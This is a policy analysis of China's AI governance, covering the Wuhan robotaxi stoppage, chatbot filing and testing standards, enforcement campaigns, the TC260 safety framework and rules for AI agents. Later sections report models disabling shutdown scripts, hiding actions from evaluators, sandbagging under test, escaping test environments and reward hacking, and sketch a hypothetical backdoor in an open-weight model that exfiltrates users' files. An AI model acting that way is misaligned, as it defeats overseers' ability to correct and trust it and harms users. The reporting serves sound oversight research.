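The authorities' response was close to a textbook case of trigger-based regulation. Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan the next day, and the city's transport bureau opened an investigation and promised to publish its findings. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China issued no new robotaxi permits for several months. By 16 June, drafters had completed a mandatory national standard that requires a car to cope by itself when its connection or remote assistance fails. Work on the standard presumably began before the stoppage,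 but this requirement directly addresses the stoppage's apparent cause.

Expansion resumed quickly. Shenzhen had already revised its driverless-vehicle law on 25 May. Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026) describes this as the first major revision of China's earliest local law on such vehicles. In July, Momenta received a permit to test robotaxis there. Tessier's *Robotaxis en Chine* (2026) treats the permit as a sign that the freeze was ending. Baidu's cars reappeared in outer districts of Wuhan in August. In October, Guangzhou allowed the carmaker Xpeng to carry paying passengers in driverless taxis, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

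The Wuhan case supports Angela Zhang's argument that this system can move fast, both in opening roads and in closing them. It also adds to the system's drawbacks. The sandbox covered 3,000 square kilometres, so a failure inside it disrupted a major city. In September, after the partial restart, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the specific cause or what it had changed. Residents therefore had to trust that the cars were safer than before.

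Waiting until something goes wrong before acting is also unusually easy to justify for driverless cars. The failure was obvious within minutes, the police knew which company to call, and Baidu could take most of the fleet off the road for months. Regulators would have none of those advantages with a model whose weights thousands of people had already downloaded.

### Is the plan cautious about AI?

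Readers of the plan have formed opposite impressions of its tone. The columnist Chen (2026), in *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, finds it "remarkably subdued". Chen contrasts this with the success of Chinese developers, who made seven of the 28 highest-ranked language models on one index in March 2026. Caixin's digest of the column attributes the caution to fear of disrupting the labour market. Costigan's point about the government steering discussion away from AGI is a similar reading.

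Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute finds the plan full of calls to "accelerate", military metaphors and references to winning the initiative in "fierce international competition". In the DigiChina collection, Chorzempa compares it to the Trump administration's support for AI "accelerationists" over people worried about catastrophe. Triolo argues that AI has become "the organizing logic for a broad industrial transformation". In March 2026, major Chinese banks were increasing their lending to technology firms, and some aimed to increase loans to innovative companies by around 30 per cent.

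These readings conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different kinds of AI. The restraint Costigan sees in the plan applies to AGI. For ordinary applications, Costigan describes a government that pushes companies to upgrade old industries and expand business uses. *China's Next Technology Push*, a short analysis from the German Marshall Fund, likewise concludes that Beijing puts broad use of AI ahead of frontier innovation.

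Restraint about AGI also doesn't amount to caution about safety. A government short of advanced chips has good economic reasons to prefer cheap, useful applications to an expensive race to AGI, and the plan doesn't cite danger as a reason for going slowly. If China does go slowly at the frontier, that may delay some of the worst risks, but only as a side effect. Chorzempa and Triolo's reading is the better one for the AI that people will encounter at work, in clinics and in shops.

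Adoption may be slower than the plan calls for. Arcesati notes that local governments are short of cash, many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit, and some state bodies are rigid and weak on technology. These obstacles could slow AI Plus more than anything in Chapter 14 does. But they would not make deployment safer, and a poor county with a target to meet may well cut spending on testing first.

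### Police, censors and the armed forces

Balancing safety with the spread of AI is hard when the state itself is the user, because the state has to restrain itself. Chapter 13 requires the government to be prudent when it deploys large models, but neither that chapter nor Box 10 explains what prudence would mean for a police force.

The State Council's guidance is much more explicit about goals. It calls for AI in "public security early warning" and police management, and for a greater ability to use AI in "maintaining and shaping national security". Chongqing's programme lists specific applications, including automatic patrols for abnormal events, checks on evidence, the handling of petitions, and risk analysis of "key persons", a police term for people singled out for attention. Arcesati reports that the Party has celebrated AI as a way to predict protests as well as crime.

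A false alarm from such a system could bring the police to someone's door. Yet the passages on policing in the plan and the guidance set no accuracy standard, require no human review, and give the person concerned no way to challenge the result. The plan does contain some general protections on paper. Chapter 58 promises to protect personal dignity and strengthen oversight of law enforcement, and the crackdown on privacy breaches in Chapter 14 contains no exemption for officials. Chongqing also proposes to use AI to supervise how officers handle cases, which might restrain some abuses, though both the AI and the officers would belong to the state.

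In online control, unlike in policing, the official idea of safety favours more deployment. Chapter 52 continues the "Qinglang" campaigns against rumours, online bullying and "other forms of disorder". Mei Danowski, writing for DigiChina, notes that the campaigns date from 2016 and also target other content that regulators dislike. Under the guidance, AI should help to identify information precisely and handle risks in real time. The Strategist argues that the official formula "safe, reliable and controllable" ties AI to political stability and the Party's authority. By that standard, a model is safe if it refuses to discuss a banned subject, and using it to find people who do discuss the subject is a successful application. Stronger safety rules of this kind would not protect anyone from censorship.

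The military chapters contain even fewer limits. *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare* (Nishanth P, 2026), from the defence publisher Janes, describes a shift by the People's Liberation Army towards warfare built around AI, autonomous systems and networks. The plan calls for unmanned and intelligent forces, ways to counter those of an enemy, and better use of military data. Chapter 56, in EUCLERA's translation, also calls for the state to improve how the armed forces adopt frontier civilian technology and to make military and civilian standards work together. Advances made under AI Plus could therefore be used in weapons.

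The military may have rules on human control that the plan doesn't mention, because an army wouldn't normally publish its rules for using weapons in a public economic plan. But the plan does cover military management, including budgets, procurement and the evaluation of major projects.

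## Which existing rules does the plan tell regulators to strengthen?

Companies that offer AI to the public in China face much more detailed rules than the police or the armed forces do. Chapter 14 mostly consolidates these rules, as AI Safety in China points out. Its provisions on algorithm registration, transparency management and security assessment refer mainly to four sets of departmental rules, all of which can apply to a single chatbot. The CAC and other agencies brought them into force between 2022 and 2025.

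The heaviest duties apply to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". CAC rules from 2018 define these as forums, chat groups, live streams and any other service that gives the public a way to express opinions or could move people to act together. Providers must assess the security of such a service, or pay someone else to do so, and send the authorities a report.

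### The four sets of rules

The rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. According to Han Kun Law Offices' guide for companies, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), they cover news feeds, short-video suggestions, search rankings, online shopping and systems that make dispatch decisions. Providers must let users switch off personalised recommendations and must explain the basic logic behind them. They may not charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits. Providers with influence over public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms within ten working days of launch.

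A provider that breaks these rules usually gets a warning and an order to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, regulators can suspend its information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, which is trivial for a large platform. The CAC shares enforcement with other agencies. Toner, Creemers and Webster note in their translation of the rules, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), that the final version gave the MIIT and other agencies a role that the draft had not.

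"Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for technology that generates or alters text, sound, images or video, including deepfakes. The rules on it date from January 2023 and cover services that offer such tools and firms that supply the technology. Both must file their algorithms if they can influence public opinion. A tool that edits faces or voices must prompt its users to get separate consent from the person concerned, and services must clearly label output that could mislead the public. The rules leave penalties to other laws.

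Seven agencies led by the CAC issued the rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. They apply to anyone who provides generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawful training data, protect what users type in, handle complaints, and stop illegal output and correct the model that produced it. Services with influence over public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the CAC. Penalties come from the laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. The cybersecurity law has carried heavier fines since January 2026. Where those laws don't specify a penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend the service.

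The labelling rules, in force since September 2025, apply to content after a model has produced it. AI services must add a visible or audible label, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and mark posts that appear to be AI-generated. App stores must ask developers whether their products generate content and check their labelling. Nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. Here too, the penalties come from other laws.

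Fines therefore matter less than the power to suspend a service or have it removed from an app store. A month offline could put a start-up with a single product out of business.

### Who is exempt

The generative AI rules do not apply to companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. A bank can give its staff an internal assistant without filing, and a laboratory can train and study a model of any size. The rules also don't cover models that the police use only internally, so the most intrusive uses of AI in the AI Plus programme largely fall outside them.

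This exemption makes sense if the danger is in what the public sees, but it works badly for risks that arise before release, such as the theft of a powerful model or an accident during testing. The rules also don't specify whether publishing a model's weights counts as providing a service, so it is unclear whether they cover open-source developers. They plainly cover a company that runs a public chatbot on those weights.

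Some public services have lighter requirements. A tool without influence over public opinion must follow the general rules but does not have to file. An app that calls a model already on file, for example through a programming interface, goes through a simpler procedure with the local internet regulator. Official notices call the full procedure filing (*beian*) and the simpler one registration (*dengji*), though English reports often use the two words interchangeably.

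### New rules in 2026

The CAC has kept adding rules for particular uses. In January 2026 it issued a trial "negative list" of algorithm practices that food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, shopping and travel platforms should avoid. Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026) mentions discriminatory allocation of orders, unfair pricing and excessive penalties for late delivery. The list closely matches the plan's sentence on platforms, merchants and workers. In April the CAC published draft measures on digital humans, according to Han Kun's list of that month's new regulations, and in July rules on human-like AI companions took effect.

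A proposal published on 3 July to rewrite the Internet Information Services Measures could matter more than any of these. The Measures, a State Council regulation from 2000, underlie much of China's internet control. MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026) reports that the regulation would grow from 27 articles to 94. A new section on "intelligent information services" would require labels on AI-generated content and forbid companies from forcing users to accept such services, according to a summary of the draft by the business outlet Yicai (2026). It would also strengthen the response to "relatively large" AI safety risks, which the summary doesn't define.

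Most of this is already in the CAC's rules, but the revision would give it higher legal rank. CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) reports that the draft requires influential services to undergo a security assessment. Since departmental rules depend on higher-ranking law, the revision would give the CAC a firmer legal basis for its AI rules. It would also let regulators blacklist serious offenders and bar them from the industry, which should deter companies more than a fine of 100,000 yuan.

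### Launching a chatbot, step by step

The rules are general, and most of the numbers come from a technical standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published it in English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei's cloud company and DeepSeek helped to draft the standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the police ministry. The "T" in its number means that it is recommended, not mandatory. But according to its introduction, it supports filing, registration and testing, so a company that ignored it would have trouble showing that its product was ready.

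A company that wants to offer the public a chatbot built on its own language model must start by checking the training data. Before collecting text from a website or other source, it must check a random sample. If more than 5 per cent of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the company may not collect from that source. It must repeat the check on the text it does collect, then filter everything that remains.

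The company also faces limits on how it gets its data. It may not copy from websites that forbid automated collection, and it needs contracts for data it buys. To use personal information, it needs the consent of the people concerned or another legal basis. CSET doubts how far regulators can enforce the stricter of these requirements, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese developers release new models. That doubt seems fair, because an inspector who samples a few thousand items from a collection of billions will miss a great deal.

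Next, the company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions designed to draw out bad answers. The questions must cover 31 types of risk in five groups: violations of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial wrongs, harm to individuals' rights, and answers too inaccurate or useless for sensitive services such as medical information. The company must update the questions at least monthly. It must also keep a list of at least 10,000 banned or suspicious keywords and update it weekly.

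Two more banks test refusals, one with at least 500 questions the chatbot should refuse and the other with at least 500 it should answer. Without the second bank, a developer could pass with a chatbot that refused anything difficult.

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each kind (text, images and so on) | 96% acceptable |
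| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the risk questions | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The 90 per cent mark is much weaker because it is an average over all 31 risks. For one of them, danger to a person's physical or mental health, the standard requires only 20 questions, or 1 per cent of a bank of 2,000. A chatbot could give harmful answers to all 20 and still pass.

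The company then submits its results to the local office of the internet regulator, and the national CAC completes the filing. *Beian* normally means notifying the authorities, but this process is closer to asking for permission, because it takes much longer than a notification would. In Beijing, officials had cut the average time to two months by February 2026, partly by giving applicants one-to-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

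Once the company has a filing number, it must display the number and the model's name prominently or on the product's details page. It must also tell users what the service is for, what its limits are and what personal information it collects. Together with the labels, these disclosures are probably most of what "transparency management" means in the plan. Users learn from them which model they are using but very little about how it performed in the tests.

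For a text chatbot, the visible label can be a notice beside the conversation. Files that users download need their own visible label as well as the hidden one. One gap is that a company may omit the visible label at a user's request, provided it makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling and keeps a record for at least six months. The hidden label remains, but most people who see the content won't look for it.

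After launch, the company must monitor what users type and how the chatbot replies, with enough staff for the size of the service. It must cut off users who repeatedly enter banned material. It must also let users easily opt out of having their conversations used for training, for example within four clicks of the main screen. Each important update to the model requires a new internal safety assessment. Regulators can inspect at any time and require the company to explain its training data and algorithms. App stores provide another check. Huawei has added a review of filing and labelling to its store, as Wang reports in *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (2026).

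### How much of the testing is political?

The main criticism of this system is that much of its "safety" testing is censorship, and the standard offers good evidence for this. Its first group of risks begins with inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, followed by harm to the "national image" and threats to national unity and social stability. The standard requires at least 200 keywords for each risk in this group and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but requires none for the other three groups.

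The questions that a chatbot should *not* refuse are just as political. They must cover 13 subjects, nine of which concern China: its political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history, and heroes and martyrs. A developer therefore has to make the chatbot give acceptable answers to ordinary questions about the political system, rather than have it refuse all questions about Chinese politics.

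The standard requires 50 questions on each of the eight risks in the "core values" group and each of the nine kinds of discrimination, and 20 on each of the other 14 risks.

| Group of risks | Types of risk | Minimum questions | Share of minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Socialist core values" | 8 | 400 | 35% |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | 40% |
| Commercial wrongs, individual rights, unreliable answers | 14 | 280 | 25% |

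The first group also includes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, which many democracies restrict as well. Only three of its eight risks are political in the narrow sense, and they account for 150 of the 1,130 questions. But these numbers are minimums. The company chooses the other 870 or more questions, and will presumably add many on politics if it fears the CAC. A regulator is also likely to be more lenient about a clumsy answer on age discrimination than about one on the Party's leadership.

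The rules protect users in some ways that have little to do with politics. Users can stop a company from training on their conversations. Parents can limit a child's use, and services that aren't suitable for children must keep them out. Developers must check their models for hidden backdoors and fix security flaws. Developers also need safeguards that match the risk when their services are used for medical information, counselling or finance, though the standard sets no separate pass mark for these uses.

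Angela Huyue Zhang's verdict that Chinese AI rules have "little protective value" is therefore too harsh for this standard, at least on paper. But the protection is shallow, because the 31 risks do not specifically include help with weapons or cyberattacks, or a model that escapes human control. A model could be very good at writing malicious code and still pass. Some companies go further on their own. The developer MiniMax identifies and blocks attempts to write viruses and phishing software, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* for July 2026, which summarises a CAC announcement.

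### How many services have registered

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and another 955 apps or functions had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. The first ten months of 2026 brought 497 new filings, more than the 446 in the whole of 2025. Total registrations, which cover apps that use someone else's model, grew faster than total filings and more than doubled over the same ten months.

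Filing now also covers AI that runs on the phone itself. The first seven such services, including those from Apple, Samsung and Huawei, completed filing in July, and three more did so in September and October.

Some of the 1,245 filed services are adaptations of other filed models. Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* reports that, of 201 models filed in Beijing, developers built 92 independently and adapted the other 109 from models already on file. If other cities are similar, just over half of the country's filed services are adaptations and could share any flaws in the original models.

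The CAC's notice omits the number of applications that failed or that companies withdrew, so the totals don't show how demanding the process is. It also omits the total for the separate register of algorithms under the 2022 and 2023 rules.

### Enforcement

The CAC enforces its AI rules largely through campaigns, in which local offices and platforms focus on chosen problems for a few months. The 2026 AI campaign began in April. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) describes it as a four-month effort against disinformation and malicious content that would also check whether large models had registered and had proper safety reviews. The CAC ran it in two phases. The table combines figures from Wang and from Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026).

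| | First phase, results on 6 July | Second phase, results on 2 September |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Unfiled models, weak filters, poisoned training data, missing labels | False information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors |
| Websites, apps and other products | Over 14,000 | Over 2,400 |
| Items of content removed | Over 6 million | Over 5.61 million |
| Accounts punished | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |

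The first phase also removed nine open-source datasets and more than 1,300 AI-related goods from sale. In the 2025 campaign, regulators had dealt with just over 3,500 products by June, according to The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). The fourfold rise could reflect stricter enforcement or the larger number of AI products on the market. The first-phase total also combines websites, apps and AI agents, and one person can make an agent in an afternoon.

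Most of the known action against deepfakes concerns impersonation. The cases that the CAC published in September included accounts that had used face- and voice-swapping tools to pose as public figures, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Video and social media platforms, including Douyin and Weibo, have expanded their databases for recognising altered faces and cloned voices. The campaign's totals don't show whether deepfakes became rarer.

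Action on missing labels has moved from users towards companies. In February 2026 regulators punished 13,421 accounts for spreading false content without an AI label, and on 12 February the CAC also closed several investigations into platforms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms* (2026). In April the authorities punished three platforms for breaking the labelling rules. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) lists official inquiries, correction orders, warnings and penalties for the individuals responsible. These measures are mild for a company, though the threat to individual managers may have more effect.

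The record on privacy is the thinnest. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) includes apps that violate privacy among the campaign's targets, but the published results give no separate figure for them. Other agencies do some of this work. For example, Jiangsu province's telecoms regulator published its first list of the year of apps that infringed users' rights in February, according to Merits & Tree's digest for that month. The list covers apps in general, so it is weak evidence about AI.

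Politics is as visible in enforcement as in the test questions. In June the CAC announced penalties for accounts that had used AI to spread false military information, saying they had misled the public and "damaged the military's image" (Jiang, *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information*, 2026). A campaign before the Spring Festival holiday covered both AI misuse and the malicious incitement of "negative sentiments" (Jiang, *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation*, 2026). Faked battle videos and cloned voices that ask pensioners for money can do real harm, but the CAC's totals combine such cases with posts that merely embarrass the government, so the 11.6 million items removed in the 2026 campaign don't measure how much safer users have become.

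## What would the risk management and emergency system for AI consist of?

Filing tests and clean-up campaigns deal mainly with the content that chatbots and platforms show the public. Other dangers, such as an agent wiping a company's records or a model helping a criminal break into a hospital's network, require a system for detecting them early, warning those exposed and stopping them. The plan's provisions on lifecycle risk management and on monitoring, early warning and emergency response suggest such a system but do not describe it. By December 2026 China had many of the parts, including a detailed official catalogue of risks, several testing programmes and guidance on AI agents. Most of them were voluntary, and it was unclear which agency would take charge in an emergency.

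### From Xi's remarks to the plan

The plan's wording on monitoring, warning and response comes from the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI, its second on the subject after one in 2018. At such sessions, members hear from an expert and Xi sets out the leadership's view. DigiChina notes that the fullest public account is a Xinhua report. In the translation published by CSET, Xi described AI's risks as "unprecedented" and told officials to "construct systems for technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response".

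Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* ranked Xi's phrase among the most specific discussions of AI safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document. A Party meeting in 2024 had promised only oversight systems to ensure AI safety. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, found Xi's language closest to documents that a new Chinese AI safety body had circulated shortly before at the Paris AI summit.

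Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the Politburo, warned that summer that people could lose control of self-improving AI systems, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference. People worried about severe risks therefore probably had some influence on the phrase, though it doesn't mention any particular risk.

Xi spoke of "technology monitoring", which could include tracking what new models are able to do. The plan instead uses "safety monitoring", which sounds more like watching systems already in use. It would be a mistake to read much into one changed word, but the difference matters for frontier risks because a warning that arrives only after deployment may come too late.

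In March 2026, the NDRC also called for faster work on an AI risk prevention framework, but the most developed framework so far comes from a standards committee.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

That committee is TC260, which writes China's national cybersecurity standards. It published version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024, version 2.0 in September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the CAC guided the latest version and that one of the CAC's technical centres helped write it. The framework is therefore a good guide to what the regulator's experts worry about.

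The framework is not legally binding, but companies have a reason to follow it. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies.

The first version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* concentrated on two classes of risk, and version 2.0 gave more attention to a third, the wider effects of AI on society. Version 3.0 (2026) keeps all three.

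| Class of risk | Where the danger comes from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Flaws in models, data, algorithms or computing | False statements, poisoned training data, a model that takes permissions nobody gave it |
| Application | Use, misuse and abuse | Agents with too much access, robots that injure people, automated cyberattacks |
| Derivative | Effects on society and humanity | Harm to jobs and ethics, AI that escapes human control |

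Version 2.0 also began to sort risks by severity, though Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes this as "exploring" methods of grading. In version 3.0, the grade depends on where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread, and the safeguards are supposed to match the grade. This spells out the "tiered management" in Chapter 14. If assessors give heavy weight to how widely a system has spread, a very capable model that only a few researchers use could get a low grade, although an accident with it might be worse than one with a popular photo app.

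In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern in version 2.0 about severe risks such as the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. Version 2.0 also listed the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Its proposed remedies were less impressive, and Sheehan and Singer found little to counter the misuse of open-source models.

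Version 3.0 is more concrete about how control might fail, and few regulators anywhere have written about this so directly. It describes reported cases in which models altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, hid what they had done from evaluators, or deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested. In other cases, models trying to raise their test scores broke out of the test environment and into real computer systems. The preface adds that AI shows signs of speeding up its own improvement and could develop faster than humans can predict or control.

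The framework also repeats Xi's phrase, including "technology monitoring", in its principle on preventing loss of control. It calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic risks from AI. Both passages state aims without setting a level of danger at which a developer must stop.

The framework's lifecycle guidance comes closer to a working method. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes that version 2.0 already gave technical advice for each stage of the lifecycle. Under version 3.0, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), companies should build safety into design, development, launch, operation and withdrawal. They should assess themselves first, then outside testers should check the results, and regulators should carry out spot checks. If ministries made this sequence mandatory, the plan's lifecycle provision would contain concrete requirements.

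### Who tests models for severe risks?

Monitoring needs tests that can find a dangerous ability before someone uses it. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a frontier risk framework with Concordia AI, along with a set of evaluations. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes this work as building on best practice elsewhere. For each danger, the lab set a yellow line that gives early warning and a red line beyond which the risk is intolerable.

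The lab tested leading Chinese and foreign models for seven dangers, including cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception of the people in charge and self-replication. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the lab could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. These results are well over a year old and describe models much weaker than those of late 2026.

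Concordia AI runs its own monitoring platform for frontier risks. The 2026 issues of its *AI Safety in China* report that in the first quarter, developers' safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, after a new version of the platform came out, Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that rise may come from the new tests rather than the new models, but it is a large change for a few months.

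The government also has testers at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the MIIT, which issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark in February 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* calls it the benchmark's most thorough revision yet. The original tests covered harmful content, resistance to attack and safety in use. Version 2.0 adds tests for self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, and for particular sectors such as energy.

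The first benchmark included topics such as a model's "appeal for power", but ChinAI, a newsletter of translations, points out that an update in May 2025 reported only on hallucination. In a later CAICT report, all fifteen models made things up more than 10 per cent of the time. This finding is useful, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether a model would resist being switched off. CAICT's January 2026 research report describes defences against AI risks as still at an exploratory stage.

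One set of published results concerns a severe risk, the use of AI in cyberattacks. A major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against such use, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The finding shows that Chinese institutes can look for such faults, but it is less clear that anyone had to fix them.

Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC technical centre that helped to write version 3.0, told state media that China still needs regular specialist tests for contaminated training data, backdoors (hidden triggers that make a system misbehave) in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards, CNR reports. The filing standard already requires developers to check for backdoors, so Wang presumably means that nobody does so routinely and independently.

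### What developers have promised

Seventeen Chinese companies have signed voluntary safety commitments coordinated by China's AI Industry Alliance. According to China Daily, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions these commitments alongside the governance framework. In 2025 the companies renewed them under the China AI Safety and Development Association, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek, perhaps the best-known Chinese developer, was missing from the second round.

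The association is a network of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks, not a government testing agency. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how leading Chinese AI thinkers created it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. It has mainly represented China abroad. It has no power to demand a model from a company or to delay a release.

Some Chinese firms also signed the voluntary commitments that governments and developers agreed in Seoul in 2024, which include publishing a framework for severe risks. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) names five companies, all American, that had published and updated fuller safety frameworks by July 2026. It finds that even those frameworks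 sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules on who decides.

Chinese developers have done more since then. In October 2026, Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had set up a new safety department and that the developer of the Kimi models had acted to curb their use in cyberattacks. DeepSeek had described how it reduces "reward hacking", in which an agent exploits a flaw in how its trainers score it. These steps are sensible, but each company took them voluntarily and could reverse them without telling anyone.

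### Rules for AI agents

AI agents make this loose arrangement harder to maintain because they take actions. Early in 2026, the spread of OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, alarmed Chinese officials. A state media commentary warned that such agents need direct control of a computer, so an error can cause a mistaken trade, a machine failure or a leak of private data. It added that people had induced agents to launch cyberattacks.

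On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the MIIT issued joint opinions on AI agents. According to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), they were meant to carry out the AI Plus guidance and foster orderly growth, so one document again combines promotion with control. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* adds that officials had blocked the foreign purchase of Manus, a maker of agents, about two weeks earlier. Beijing evidently sees agents as a strategic asset as well as a hazard.

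Cowhig (2026), a translator of Chinese policy documents, published the opinions with an AI-generated commentary. According to the commentary, the opinions list "loss of control during operation" as a danger and call for limits on access and behaviour, records that investigators can trace, and security tests. If so, ministries have addressed a version of the loss-of-control problem in a policy document about ordinary products, though the phrase probably refers to an agent that exceeds its instructions, such as a shopping assistant that empties an account, rather than an AI system that resists its developers.

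The opinions need standards or rules to become enforceable, and TC260 has started on the standards. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report that proposes eight standards, six of them for the next one or two years. The standards would cover security testing, links between agents and the classification of uses by risk. Most of the dangers the report describes are everyday ones, such as leaked data and cascading failures, but its measures include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

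Version 3.0 of the governance framework followed quickly, in the same year that agents first alarmed officials. It has a separate appendix on managing agents' risks, which is longer than the other two appendices combined.

### Emergency plans, incident reports and drills

China added AI safety to its national public safety and emergency planning in early 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Officials who prepare for floods and epidemics therefore have a mandate to think about AI too. The mandate is broad and leaves practical questions open, such as how many people an AI failure must affect before it counts as an emergency.

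The standards body has tried to supply detail with guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* finds them brief on frontier risks. The same issue concludes that the AI clause the legislature added to the Cybersecurity Law creates no new legal requirements. The clause therefore gives companies no AI-specific duty to follow the guidelines.

Reporting duties are stricter in ordinary cybersecurity. According to the AI-generated commentary that Cowhig published, the deadline for reporting significant incidents is between one and four hours in some cases, and there are penalties for hiding them or reporting late. Anyone can also report an incident to the CAC through its 12387 service. These duties would apply if an AI system brought down a network or leaked a database.

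They are poorly suited to other AI dangers. If a developer finds in testing that its new model gives accurate help with a nerve agent or deceives its evaluators, there may be no cybersecurity incident to report, because no network has failed and no data has leaked. Reports of such cases are the most important for an early warning system, because there is still time to act.

During the March 2026 meetings, Miao Wei, a former head of the MIIT, made the more practical suggestion of an emergency mechanism shared by several departments, with regular drills, according to AI Safety in China. The proposal appeared in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. A drill would be inexpensive and would quickly show whether the CAC, the MIIT and the police agreed on who was in charge. Miao knows the ministries well, and may have made the proposal because he doubted that they would agree. At the end of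 the year, the mechanism still appeared to be only a proposal.

Delegates from the security industry wanted more technology instead. Zhou Hongyi and Qi Xiangdong, who warned about hacker agents and loss of control at the same meetings, both called for AI in cyber defence. So did Zong Qiang of China Telecom, who put the success rate of some voice-cloning frauds at close to 100 per cent, a figure that is hard to believe. According to The Star, Qi told reporters that the security problems of robots and other physical AI were "only just emerging". Better defences would help against attacks but do little about a fault in a model that thousands of organisations already use.

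### A dangerous fault in an open-weight model

A fault in an open-weight model is a good test of the system, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models. One such model could contain a backdoor that makes any agent built on it send its user's files to a stranger whenever it reads a web page with a certain phrase. Hospitals, banks and software firms in China and abroad might be running thousands of copies, many of them modified.

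An outside researcher would most likely be the first to find a hidden trigger in a model. The filing tests check a chatbot's answers to set questions, so they would probably miss a trigger that nobody knew to try. Security companies, CAICT and Concordia AI might find one, but none has a duty to keep examining every popular model. Open weights help because anyone can inspect them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the software-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to investigate a breach after American models' safeguards blocked the work.

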